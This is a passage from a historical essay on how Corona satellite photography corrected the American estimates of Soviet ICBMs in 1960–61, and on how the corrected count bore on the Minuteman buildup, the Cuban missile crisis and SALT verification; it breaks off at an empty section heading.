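Analysts decided to look for missile sites along the railways first. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, and a site had to store at least five large rail tank cars of propellant for each missile. The Soviets could probably move the missile long distances only by train, so every site would need a railway spur. On the day the first successful Corona was launched, an interagency committee listed its 32 most important targets in the Soviet Union, many of which were stretches of railway rather than particular towns.

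The missile's range narrowed the search at first. The early SS-6 could fly about 5,000 nautical miles, so to hit most of the United States the Soviets would have had to base it in the far north-west or the Far East. In 1960 they tested a version that could fly 7,000. They could then base it almost anywhere in the country, and the most suitable region ran from around Moscow to Lake Baikal.

The analysts also needed to know what a launch site looked like, so they studied the test range at Tyuratam. The original launch area, which the U-2 had photographed in 1957, had a huge pad and pit. In late 1959 the Soviets began building a simpler launch area there, a pair of pads without pits that analysts called area C, and a U-2 photographed it under construction. In June 1961 the analysts judged that a working site would look roughly like area C. They expected launchers in pairs several miles apart,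 with shared buildings for fuel, guidance and checking the missiles.

Yurya, north of the city of Kirov, was one of about a dozen places the agencies still suspected that June. Gary Powers was due to photograph it on 1 May 1960, but the Soviets shot down his U-2 that day. Parkinson and Potter believe that his flight would have identified launch facilities there and at Plesetsk, further north. Corona photographed the area instead. In July 1961, after two successful missions that summer, the CIA's photo interpreters identified Yurya as an ICBM launch complex. In August they reported a possible site near Kostroma.

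These were the first launch complexes outside the test range that the agencies had positively identified, and they looked much like the installations on the range. NIE 11-8/1-61, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), sets out the new evidence and lists five confirmed or possible complexes. The agencies had already suspected three of them, Yurya, Plesetsk and Verkhnyaya Salda, but not Kostroma or Yoshkar-Ola. Flights over only the suspected sites would have missed those two, which is a good argument for broad photographic coverage.

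Photographs that showed no missile sites were just as important. By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, and many of the places they had previously suspected had turned out to have none. They also thought a site took 18 to 24 months to build, so a stretch of railway with no construction beside it in July 1961 was unlikely to have a working missile site before 1963. Analysts could therefore draw conclusions about the near future as well as the present, which they could not do from the 1956 photographs of empty bomber bases.

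Still, more than half is not all. The agencies arrived at their range of 10 to 25 launchers by making two different assumptions about the rest of the country:

- The low figure counted launchers at Tyuratam and at one working complex, perhaps Plesetsk.
- The high figure added a few more complexes of SS-6 missiles that Corona might have missed.

The agencies forecast 75–125 launchers for mid-1963 in the same way. For the high figure, they assumed that the Soviets were building eight complexes of eight launchers each and would start four more by the end of the year. Those 96 launchers and the 25 that already existed make 121. For the low figure, they assumed six complexes under way, two more to come and about 10 existing launchers, which makes 74 if each complex again had eight. The later CIA count for mid-1963 was 91. Once the agencies were counting construction sites instead of guessing about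 factories, they could forecast two years ahead quite well.

The Air Force dissented again. It thought the Soviets had deployed the SS-6 in substantial numbers because the missile had been available early and performed well. But even the Air Force cut its figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50.

This time the result became public four days after the estimate, when Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported in the Washington Post that the estimated maximum number of Soviet missiles had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. President Kennedy and Khrushchev now both had to deal with a gap that favoured the United States.

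### Why the first film did not settle the question

The CIA had its first satellite photographs in August 1960, thirteen months before the agencies issued the new estimate. Mechanical failures caused much of the delay. Of the next four satellites with cameras, one failed to reach orbit, one dropped its capsule outside the recovery zone, where it sank, and one broke its film. Only the December 1960 mission succeeded. Two more satellites then failed to reach orbit, and the next film did not arrive until June 1961. By early August, the CIA had attempted 17 camera missions and recovered usable photographs from four. The agencies had approved their previous estimate on June 7, nine days before the third of those four successful missions launched.

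The early film was also hard to read. The first mission gave no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. The December mission photographed Plesetsk, and the CIA's missile analysts wrote a long report on whether it was an ICBM site. But in June the Army and Navy still called the evidence tenuous, and interpreters did not firmly identify the SS-6 complex there until 1962. Yurya was easier to recognise, partly because the camera had improved and analysts could compare the site with area C.

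One photograph can prove that a missile site exists, but to rule out hundreds of others, analysts need photographs of most of the places where they could be. That coverage had to build up from one mission to the next. In December 1960, when only a small part of the Soviet Union was on film, analysts who believed in a large missile force could reasonably say that it was in the areas not yet photographed.

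### What the other evidence contributed

Parkinson and Potter credit satellites with ending what they call the "dark era" of research on Soviet missiles. That is fair for the last drop in the estimate, from 50–100 launchers to 10–25. But the main estimate for mid-1961 had already fallen from 140–200 to 50–100 before the summer film arrived, and other sources contributed a lot to that earlier drop.

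Signals and other technical evidence showed that the Soviets were changing missiles. On 24 October 1960, a new type of ICBM exploded on its pad at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow announced only that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of its missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to Tyuratam from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, then three months without any launches. Tests resumed early in 1961 at a faster rate than ever, but only six of the first ten missiles reached the target area, whereas about 80 per cent had done so before. In June the agencies were unsure whether this meant new parts, inexperienced crews or a new missile. They later established that the Soviets had been testing two new missiles, the SS-7 and SS-8.

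This changed how the agencies interpreted the SS-6 tests. They had assumed that the Soviets were testing the missile because they meant to deploy it widely. By September they believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for something better. The SS-6 was reliable and continued to launch spacecraft, but its fuel would not keep for long inside the missile and it needed a lot of ground equipment. The SS-7 was smaller and used fuel that crews could store. If the Soviets were waiting for the SS-7, that would explain why nobody could find the SS-6 sites, since most of them would never have been built.

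Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the CIA, first met his Western handlers in April 1961. In a CIA report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of an enormous ICBM programme but had almost nothing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because so much of its economy was working towards them.

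The agencies do not seem to have put much weight on Penkovsky's reporting. A footnote in the CIA annex of June 1961 cites recent reports from secret sources that several senior Soviet officers dismissed talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs as "idle talk". Penkovsky was probably one of those sources, since the wording is close to his. The main estimate in the same document was still 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies' caution was understandable, because Penkovsky was repeating what other officers had told him, he had only just begun to meet his handlers, and analysts had spent years worrying about Soviet deception. Inlow did take notice, and after reading the first report he reflected that three years of urgent searching had turned up little evidence of ICBM production and deployment.

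Penkovsky's documents were probably more useful over time than his remark about the hoax. He supplied about 5,000 pages in Russian. They included a secret bulletin of the missile forces, from which the CIA learned how Soviet missile units worked and who commanded them. But he could not tell the agencies what had been built along every railway line in Siberia.

In early September 1961, the Hyland panel met again to review all the evidence. It concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads, though they might have as many as 50 in use or under construction. Signals intelligence and Penkovsky had given the panel reasons to expect a small force, and Corona let it check. Without the satellite, the agencies would probably have kept lowering their estimate year by year, while the Air Force kept arguing that the missiles were in places not yet searched.

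### The missiles that were there

Corona lowered some estimates, but not the one for medium-range missiles. In June 1961 the agencies had estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, enough to reach Western Europe but not the continental United States. In September they gave the same figure with more confidence. They had firmly identified about 50 sites, with some 200 launch pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine, and they believed the belt contained about 75 sites in all.

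The new evidence did correct analysts' belief that these missiles belonged to mobile units, which would scatter from a few bases if war came. It showed that most, if not all, of the units used fixed sites in wooded areas, where they could fire from permanent pads and perhaps move afterwards.

The agencies also concluded that Soviet planners wanted more medium- and intermediate-range missiles than previously thought. In the State Department text, the agencies forecast 350–450 launchers for these missiles in 1962 or 1963, including some for a new missile with a range of 2,000 nautical miles. In June they had expected the total to stay roughly level. Khrushchev's boasts therefore had some basis, but the missiles behind them threatened Europe. Most of the Soviet force that could reach the United States still consisted of bombers and submarines.

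## Did the corrected missile count slow either side's buildup?

The corrected count helped the Kennedy administration turn down the Air Force's largest missile requests, but it did not lead the administration to cut its own plan by much. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles, almost twice Eisenhower's final goal. In October 1961, American officials announced that they knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. The following year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Historians still dispute how much the Soviet Union was reacting to what the Americans had said and built.

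### Kennedy drops the gap and keeps the buildup

Kennedy made the missile gap a major theme of his 1960 campaign. Carl Kaysen, an economist who joined his White House staff in 1961, said in a 1986 interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he thought the campaign claims still influenced officials' thinking when they decided how many missiles to buy.

The new Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, soon stopped believing in the missile gap. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a newspaper reported in early February 1961, apparently based on a briefing he had given, that the gap was unlikely to materialise. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told WGBH that he and McNamara had reviewed the intelligence and found that the United States was ahead, which he said greatly embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric may have remembered the intelligence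 as more certain than it was, since most of the intelligence agencies still estimated in June that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers.

The Kennedy administration increased the missile programme anyway. Eisenhower had set a goal of 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and authorised 19 Polaris submarines. Minuteman was a small ICBM that crews could keep ready to fire in underground silos, and each Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles that it could launch while submerged. On 20 February, about two weeks after his briefing, McNamara asked for another $2 billion for defence. The State Department volume shows that more than half of this was for strategic forces and air defence. He brought five Polaris submarines forward by ten months and proposed to double Minuteman production capacity so that he could order more missiles later.

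Apart from the missile gap, the United States had a reason to build missiles in silos and submarines, because they were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on open airfields. But the same reasoning meant that it did not need to match whatever the Soviets built. According to a State Department summary, a weapons study that McNamara heard about in his first week concluded that the country could retaliate strongly even against a threat far larger than any in the intelligence estimates.

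### How 1,000 missiles survived the new estimate

In late September 1961, days after the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a force of 900 Minuteman missiles in silos, 100 more on railway cars, and 41 Polaris submarines by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos and 300 on railway cars.

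McNamara cited the Soviet numbers to argue against the Air Force. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and described its growth as deliberate. He wrote that even if the Air Force's forecast came true, each country would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964. He was confident that the United States would detect a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, so he could wait before ordering more missiles. He planned to expand production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, after which a new silo-based Minuteman would take about 26 months to order and deploy.

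He also calculated what the extra missiles would add to a US retaliatory strike after a Soviet attack in 1967. On middling assumptions, both his force and the larger one would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The larger force would do better only against military targets, destroying 25 per cent of hardened missile silos, for example, compared with 7 per cent for his. The forces that the Air Force and Navy wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years.

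But McNamara's own plan also depended partly on old guesses. He took his list of targets from a study done in June, before the summer's satellite photographs. It allowed for as many as 2,200 targets by 1967, including 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet silos. He conceded there was no evidence yet that the Soviets were hardening any missiles.

Kaysen and Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, thought the plan was about twice as big as it needed to be. They would have bought 500 or 600 Minuteman missiles and between half and two-thirds of the submarines. Kaysen told WGBH that a smaller force could still do enough damage after a Soviet attack to deter one. He also said the United States needed fewer missiles for attacking Soviet weapons, because it now believed the Soviets had fewer weapons to hit.

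Several of Kennedy's advisers shared this view by November. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor reported that most of those who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded military need, "particularly when the more recent intelligence estimates are taken into account". They questioned, for instance, whether 41 submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities would deter any better than 29 threatening about 150. They also worried that a build-up beyond what retaliation required might lead Moscow to build more than it otherwise would. Kaysen and the Budget Bureau pressed for cuts, but Kennedy sided with McNamara.

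Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst, defended McNamara's figure with an argument about diminishing returns. Soviet people and factories were concentrated in large cities, so the first missiles would do the most damage and each further one would add less. Enthoven wanted to keep buying missiles until another would add almost no damage. Kaysen objected that each additional missile would always add some damage, so somebody still had to choose where to stop, and the same diminishing returns could justify a smaller force.

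By 1963 Kaysen had a stronger argument. In a comment that the State Department later published, he compared the missile force the Pentagon had proposed in each of three years with its estimate of what that force would have to hit:

| | 1961 plan for 1967 | 1962 plan for 1968 | 1963 plan for 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs and submarine missiles | 1,987 | 2,163 | 1,972 |
| All Soviet targets | 1,775 | 1,510 | 1,540 |
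| Most urgent Soviet targets | 1,225 | 848 | 750 |
| Soviet fixed missile sites | 925 | 612 | 550 |

The expected number of Soviet missile sites had fallen by 40 per cent, while the planned American force had hardly changed. The Pentagon had, however, changed its justification for that force. In 1961 McNamara wanted the missiles for controlled attacks on Soviet forces. A year later he put more weight on limiting damage to the United States if deterrence failed. In 1963 he relied on "assured destruction", which meant having enough weapons survive a Soviet first strike to destroy so much of Soviet society that no rational leader would launch one.

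McNamara's goal that year was 1,200 Minuteman missiles by mid-1969. Kaysen thought 950 would do nearly as well. The other 250 would make a noticeable difference to assured destruction only if six uncertain factors, such as Soviet missile accuracy and the reliability of American missiles, all turned out badly. Kaysen pointed out that even if each had a 50 percent chance of turning out badly, the chance that all six would was 1 in 64.

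The budget director, Kermit Gordon, took up the case with President Johnson that December. Gordon noted in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that the Pentagon's own figures implied the United States could achieve assured destruction under expected conditions without any Minuteman missiles, because its other forces would be enough. With 950, it would come within a percentage point of the goal even under pessimistic conditions. Gordon asked only for a slower schedule and was willing to keep 1,200 as the planning figure. Late in 1964 McNamara lowered that figure to 1,000, where it stayed.

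### Why the number did not fall further

Kaysen blamed politics, telling WGBH that McNamara had to consider what Kennedy and other Democrats had said during the campaign, and what the Air Force wanted. Kaysen had lost the argument and was speaking 25 years later, but documents from the time support him. The November 1961 memorandum contained a warning to Kennedy that much of the public believed security required ever more missiles and aircraft. Two years later Gordon noted the difficulty of getting Congress and the public to accept a budget without a further strategic build-up. Kaysen stopped pressing for 950, partly because the savings in the next budget were small and partly because he did not want to give Senator Barry Goldwater's supporters an issue before the 1964 election.

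The Air Force lobbied hard, as Gilpatric described in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986). When Kennedy sent Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg to settle strikes at missile construction sites, Air Force officers persuaded Goldberg that McNamara was wrong, and he went straight to the president to say so. Kennedy ignored the advice and told Gilpatric about it, but thought it too sensitive to mention to McNamara.

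Kaysen suspected that 1,200 was the lowest number the armed services would accept, but the services were not united. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force wanted 600 more Minuteman missiles in silos, while the Army and Navy chiefs recommended at most 100, which was also McNamara's figure. Gilpatric thought McNamara chose his numbers because he had convinced himself they were right, and said that neither the White House nor the Budget Bureau had set him a limit.

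McNamara also had reason to hedge, because he was choosing a force for 1967 and the Soviets could build hundreds of missiles by then. Photographs of launch sites gave him one or two years' warning, but they could not show what Soviet leaders would decide in 1964. He wrote in the draft memorandum that they might not have made those decisions yet, and that American choices would influence them.

Hedging explains why he wanted a margin above the best estimate, but not why the size of the force barely moved while the expected number of Soviet targets fell year after year. Politics and bargaining with the Air Force explain that better. Counting Soviet sites could also raise the requirement. An undated paper in the National Security Archive starts from about 600 known targets that the United States would need to hit quickly, including confirmed missile sites and others reported as started. It multiplies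 these by 1.67 to allow for missiles that fail, adds a few dozen sites not yet found, and arrives at 1,100 Minuteman missiles. The figure was about 1,500 with the Soviet sites forecast for 1970. By this method, each new Soviet silo found by satellite raised the requirement by more than one American missile.

The lower estimate still had some effect. McNamara would have found it much harder to refuse the Air Force's request for 2,600 missiles if the agencies had kept forecasting hundreds of Soviet ICBMs within two years. American spending on strategic offensive forces also fell, from $9.1 billion in the 1962 budget year to a planned $5.3 billion for 1965, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*. That does not prove restraint, because a government buys a missile once and keeps it for years, so spending drops after the main purchase even while the force is still growing.

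### What Johnson and McNamara said in 1967

Johnson and McNamara both later said the United States had built too much. In March 1967 Johnson told an audience in Nashville that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the space programme, because it had shown that American guesses about Soviet missiles were far too high. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said.

Johnson's remark doesn't fit the order of events for Minuteman. When the agencies corrected their estimate in September 1961, the United States had about 600 Minuteman missiles on order and none in silos. It bought hundreds more after it had the photographs. The remark applies better to the bombers of the 1950s and the first orders for missiles.

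McNamara was more careful in a September 1967 speech in San Francisco. He said that with more accurate information about planned Soviet forces, "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". He added that he was not calling the 1961 decision unjustified. The word "planned" matters because by the end of September 1961 he had a good count of the missiles the Soviets already had, but did not know how many they would build.

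That is a fair account of McNamara's problem, but it leaves out the advice he received. Kaysen and Wiesner were just as uncertain about Soviet plans, yet they had told him half the force would be enough. Better information might have helped their case, but the lack of it was not the only obstacle to a smaller force.

### Telling Moscow that its bluff had failed

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was well ahead. He did not mention satellites, but he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable as to force us to accept" Soviet boasts, in a passage quoted by realtime1960s. He said any attack that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction". He also claimed that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

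The speech was official policy. Kennedy read it in advance, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. Time magazine called it the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia.

Gilpatric later told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the speech had two purposes. One was to convince the Soviets, who were threatening Western access to Berlin, that the administration would resist. The other was to get NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces, which they would be more willing to do if they trusted American nuclear strength. The photographs had calmed officials in Washington, who then used them to put pressure on Khrushchev rather than reassure him.

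A letter in the National Library of Medicine, written from Columbia University to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, says the message would have driven a Soviet intelligence officer "up the wall". The writer adds that American officials gave NATO governments detailed briefings, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of those governments. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, wrote in his 1967 memoir that Soviet leaders already knew they were behind and were frightened to learn that the Americans knew it too.

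Khrushchev had exaggerated his missile force to make up for its small size. Once Washington could count the missiles, they also became easier to attack. During the Berlin crisis that summer, Kaysen and a Pentagon official, Harry Rowen, sketched a limited first strike against Soviet missiles and bombers. Kaysen told WGBH that they could consider it partly because the United States had identified so few working ICBM sites. He was not confident that it would work and did not recommend it. Separately, according to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on plans for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Soviet leaders could read Gilpatric's speech but not McNamara's September draft, which rejected any attempt to build a force that could disarm the Soviet Union, partly because Moscow would probably find such a force intolerable and might start an arms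 race.

### Did exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In May 1962 Khrushchev and his colleagues decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. They planned 40 launchers, 24 for missiles with a range of about 1,000 nautical miles and 16 for missiles with about twice that range. By the later CIA count, the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer. The Cuban deployment would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could reach the United States.

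It would also have been quick, because the Soviets already had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could hit American cities from Cuba. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18*, American agencies counted about 675 launch positions for these missiles in the Soviet Union and admitted that they did not understand why Moscow wanted so many for use against Europe.

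These numbers are the best evidence that Khrushchev wanted to repair the strategic balance. In his memoirs he wrote that, besides protecting Cuba, the missiles would have "equalized" the balance of power. It is harder to show that he acted because the Americans had exposed his weakness. He would have been just as short of ICBMs if Gilpatric had said nothing. But after the speech he could no longer hide the shortage until he had built more, which made a quick remedy more attractive.

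The timing does not settle whether Gilpatric's speech led to the Cuba deployment. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, answered the speech within two days, telling a Communist Party congress that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. But Soviet leaders did not decide on the deployment until seven months later. The surviving notes of their 21 May meeting on the plan do not mention the speech. They begin with how to help Cuba hold out, but they also record Khrushchev calling the deployment an offensive policy.

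Khrushchev had other motives too:

- **Cuba.** In April 1961 the CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Khrushchev expected the Americans to try again. John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles as Director of Central Intelligence, drew up a list of Soviet purposes during the crisis, and McCone (1962), in *Memorandum for Discussion*, began with what the missiles would provide for Cuba. Khrushchev also sent more than 40,000 troops and short-range nuclear weapons, which would have been useful against an invasion. Missiles that could reach most of the United States were not necessary for that.
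- **Berlin.** Khrushchev had been unable to force the Western powers out of the city. Gilpatric told WGBH that he did not regard the missiles as a major strategic move, but thought they would greatly complicate American policy on Berlin and NATO.
- **Turkey.** The United States had recently put 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Khrushchev resented them and thought the Americans should learn how it felt. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement.

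These motives are compatible, and Khrushchev may not have ranked them. The American missiles in Turkey gave him a precedent for basing his own in Cuba. His shortage of ICBMs best explains why he sent so many missiles that could reach the United States instead of a smaller garrison. Public exposure of the shortage probably made it feel more urgent, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. If it did, accurate intelligence reassured Washington but, once made public, helped push Moscow into the deployment that led to the Cuban missile crisis.

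### The Soviet buildup

Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba in the autumn of 1962. The Soviet ICBM force grew slowly at first and then very fast. The first three figures below are from the CIA's later count, and the rest are rounded from figures the Pentagon published at the time.

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 |
| Late 1966 | about 340 |
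| Late 1967 | about 720 |
| Late 1968 | about 900 |
| Late 1969 | about 1,060 |

The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1967 (1,000 Minuteman and 54 large Titans), so the Soviets overtook it in about two years.

American analysts underestimated the Soviet buildup. In October 1963 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969. They saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the American total, and thought it would accept a weaker force for a long time. They raised their forecasts as construction sped up. Between late 1965 and late 1966, they increased the number of small SS-11 missiles they expected by mid-1968 from 200–250 to 320–400. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, later used underestimates like these to argue against the idea that American exaggeration drove the arms race.

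### Was it a reaction?

Herman, the former British intelligence officer, thought the false missile gap led to the American buildup, which prompted a Soviet response, which in turn led to American fears of Soviet strength in the 1970s. He was only partly right about the first step. Eisenhower had already planned 540 Minuteman missiles and 19 Polaris submarines, and might have added more. The gap could explain at most the difference between those plans and the final 1,000 missiles and 41 submarines. McNamara approved the increase after he had stopped believing in the gap, so the gap affected the buildup mainly through campaign promises and the expectations it had created in Congress and the Air Force.

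The evidence for a Soviet response is mixed. The Soviet government approved development of the very large SS-9 missile in April 1962 and the SS-11 in March 1963, and these two missiles made up most of the later increase. Both decisions came after Kennedy's announcement of his buildup and Gilpatric's speech, and the second also came after the retreat from Cuba. Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat, wrote that a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator after the crisis that the Soviet Union would never be caught like that again. This account is second-hand, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show that the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States.

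Critics can argue that the exposure of October 1961 did not set off a rush to build. By October 1963 American satellites had found 18 launch complexes, and the Soviets had begun all of them before December 1961. Deployment stopped for a time in the summer and autumn of 1962, which the agencies put down mainly to technical trouble with the SS-7 and SS-8. Penkovsky's warning that a large missile force was coming also dated from the spring of 1961, too early for Moscow to have done much about Kennedy's new programme.

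The end of the decade also fits poorly with a simple theory of action and reaction. The Soviets kept building after the Americans had stopped at 1,054, even once they had drawn level. This could still have been a reaction, either to the American lead in bombers and submarines or to the expectation that the United States would put several warheads on each missile, as it began to do in 1970. The interviews with former Soviet officials suggest instead that missile manufacturers wanted to keep their production lines running.

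The American buildup and the humiliation in Cuba probably made Soviet leaders more willing to pay for a large missile force, though its size probably depended more on industry and the available technology. If so, a somewhat smaller American force would have made little difference. Kaysen agreed at the time, writing in 1963 that a force of 950 Minuteman missiles would give the Soviets just as much reason to protect their own missiles in silos as one of 1,200. He thought a reduction might bring some benefit if Washington told Moscow explicitly that it was lowering its goals. Without that, a change of a few hundred missiles in either direction "probably would not affect the Soviets much".

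The last step in Herman's chain can be explained without a false estimate. By 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States, and the Americans had counted them by satellite. Americans who worried about Soviet missiles in the 1970s were arguing about what a force that actually existed could do.

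## Why did satellites make arms limits possible without ending the disputes over Soviet strength?

By the late 1960s American satellites could count nearly every Soviet missile silo, and Soviet satellites could count the American ones. This allowed the two governments to sign limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 without letting inspectors into either country. But photographs of silos could not show how accurate the missiles were or what Soviet leaders wanted them for, and Americans argued about both for another fifteen years. US intelligence agencies predicted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s, and from 1974 to 1986 they expected the Soviets to modernise their forces faster than they did.

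### Why Moscow put up with satellites

Eisenhower's open skies proposal, which he made at the Geneva summit in July 1955, also called for the two countries to exchange plans of their military installations. The Soviets had little to gain, because they could learn about most American bases from published sources. American pilots, however, would have discovered how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev therefore had a military reason to refuse, besides the fear of openness that Mastny describes.

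The Soviet Union found it harder to stop or object to satellites than spy planes. Its air defences could shoot down a U-2 but could not at first reach a satellite. It had also sent Sputnik over other countries without asking, which McDonald notes set a precedent for free passage through space. Soviet diplomats still argued at the United Nations that spying from orbit was illegal, but they dropped the argument in 1963, once their own spy satellites were working. The Soviet government also avoided agreeing openly to be watched, because neither side officially admitted using spy satellites until late in the Cold War.

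By the late 1960s the Soviets had less weakness to hide. Garthoff cites a June 1958 estimate by American analysts that Moscow might take more interest in disarmament once it had a substantial ICBM force. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, as the Soviet Union was drawing level with the United States in ICBMs.

### Limits on what a camera could count

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missiles meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Interim Agreement placed a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles.

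Herman explains that the negotiators limited launchers, meaning silos and submarines' missile tubes, rather than missile production because satellites could see launchers. A factory roof hides missiles, but a silo takes many months to build and stays in place. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into finding ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

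In Article V of *1972 SALT I* (1972), each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hinder them by deliberate concealment. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices under this article, so a shipyard that already built submarines under cover could continue. Herman says that with this promise, states for the first time accepted intelligence collection as legitimate and agreed not to defend themselves against it. He also quotes W. H. Kincade, a writer on verification, who thought America's confidence in its intelligence had "allowed strategic arms limitation negotiations to begin at all".

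The SALT agreement also improved forecasts of Soviet launcher numbers. In 1970 the agencies' forecasts of the future Soviet ICBM force ranged from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers, a range Garthoff considers too wide to be of much use. In *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, a 1989 audit of its own record, the CIA found that the agencies then based their forecasts on the SALT ceiling, and that forecasts of launcher numbers were accurate throughout the 1970s.

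McDonald thinks satellites stabilised the race, mainly because each side's ability to monitor the other reduced the fear of surprise attack. He cites Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who observed that no new Soviet weapon system surprised the United States after Corona. The argument is convincing on both surprise attack and ABMs. American agencies had forecast as many as 7,000 Soviet ABM launchers, but the treaty and a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with at most 100.

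The case that the treaties limited the number of missiles is less convincing. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, five years before the 1972 agreement. The CIA's audit found that the Soviets slowed some programmes to stay within the limits. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concluded from Soviet records that internal factors, not necessarily the treaties, limited the size of the ICBM programme.

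The limits also did not cap the number of warheads. Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, and both were moving to MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The United States began deploying them in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union, and made clear it would accept no limit on them in SALT I. In the records Podvig used, the Soviets had 1,416 modern ICBMs in 1976 and 1,398 in 1990. But by Garthoff's figures, the total of all Soviet strategic warheads rose from 6,000 in 1980 to 10,700 in 1990, and the American total rose from 9,200 to 12,700.

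### Listening to missile tests

A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. A November 1975 draft of the SALT II treaty, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed verification of MIRVs (multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets) as unresolved. The final treaty, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, dealt with the problem by generally counting each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads that its type had released in a flight test.

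American analysts needed the telemetry from Soviet missile tests. When the Soviets began to encrypt some of it, the Americans objected that they could not check the limits without it. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two sides could still argue about how much telemetry verification required. The START treaty of 1991 banned encryption completely and required each side to hand over tapes of its test telemetry.

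Later treaties also required governments to make weapons visible to the other side's satellites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could ask the other to display mobile missiles six times a year. Within six hours of a request, the other side had to open the roofs of its launcher shelters, move the missiles outside, and leave them there for twelve hours.

Even clear satellite photographs could start disputes about what the Soviets were building. In the early 1970s, satellites showed new hardened silos under construction, although SALT I banned new ICBM launchers. Moscow said the silos were underground control centres. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists them among alleged Soviet violations. A 1976 CIA review, *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, reports that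 analysts were at first confused about what some of the silos were for, but describes the new construction as launch control facilities.

### The soldiers in 175 divisions

Counting had misled analysts even before satellites. The count of 175 Soviet divisions was probably right, but many of the divisions were short of soldiers. American analysts assumed the divisions averaged 70 per cent of full strength, but had good evidence only about the units in East Germany, which Moscow kept unusually well manned.

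In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces, which he put at 3,624,000, by a third. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Some CIA analysts thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and Allen Dulles ordered a new study. According to Garthoff, the American armed services first submitted figures that totaled more than the old estimate. When the CIA asked them to justify the details, they often could not. That May all the agencies accepted Khrushchev's figure as "substantially correct". Later work showed that the average division had only about half the strength the agencies had assumed.

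Estimates of Soviet troop numbers mattered because they affected how many troops NATO thought it needed and how soon it expected to need nuclear weapons in a European war. But American analysts did not always exaggerate. Soviet forces grew from fewer than 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank. The estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million, so analysts missed both the rise and the fall.

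### The Tallinn missiles and the case for MIRV

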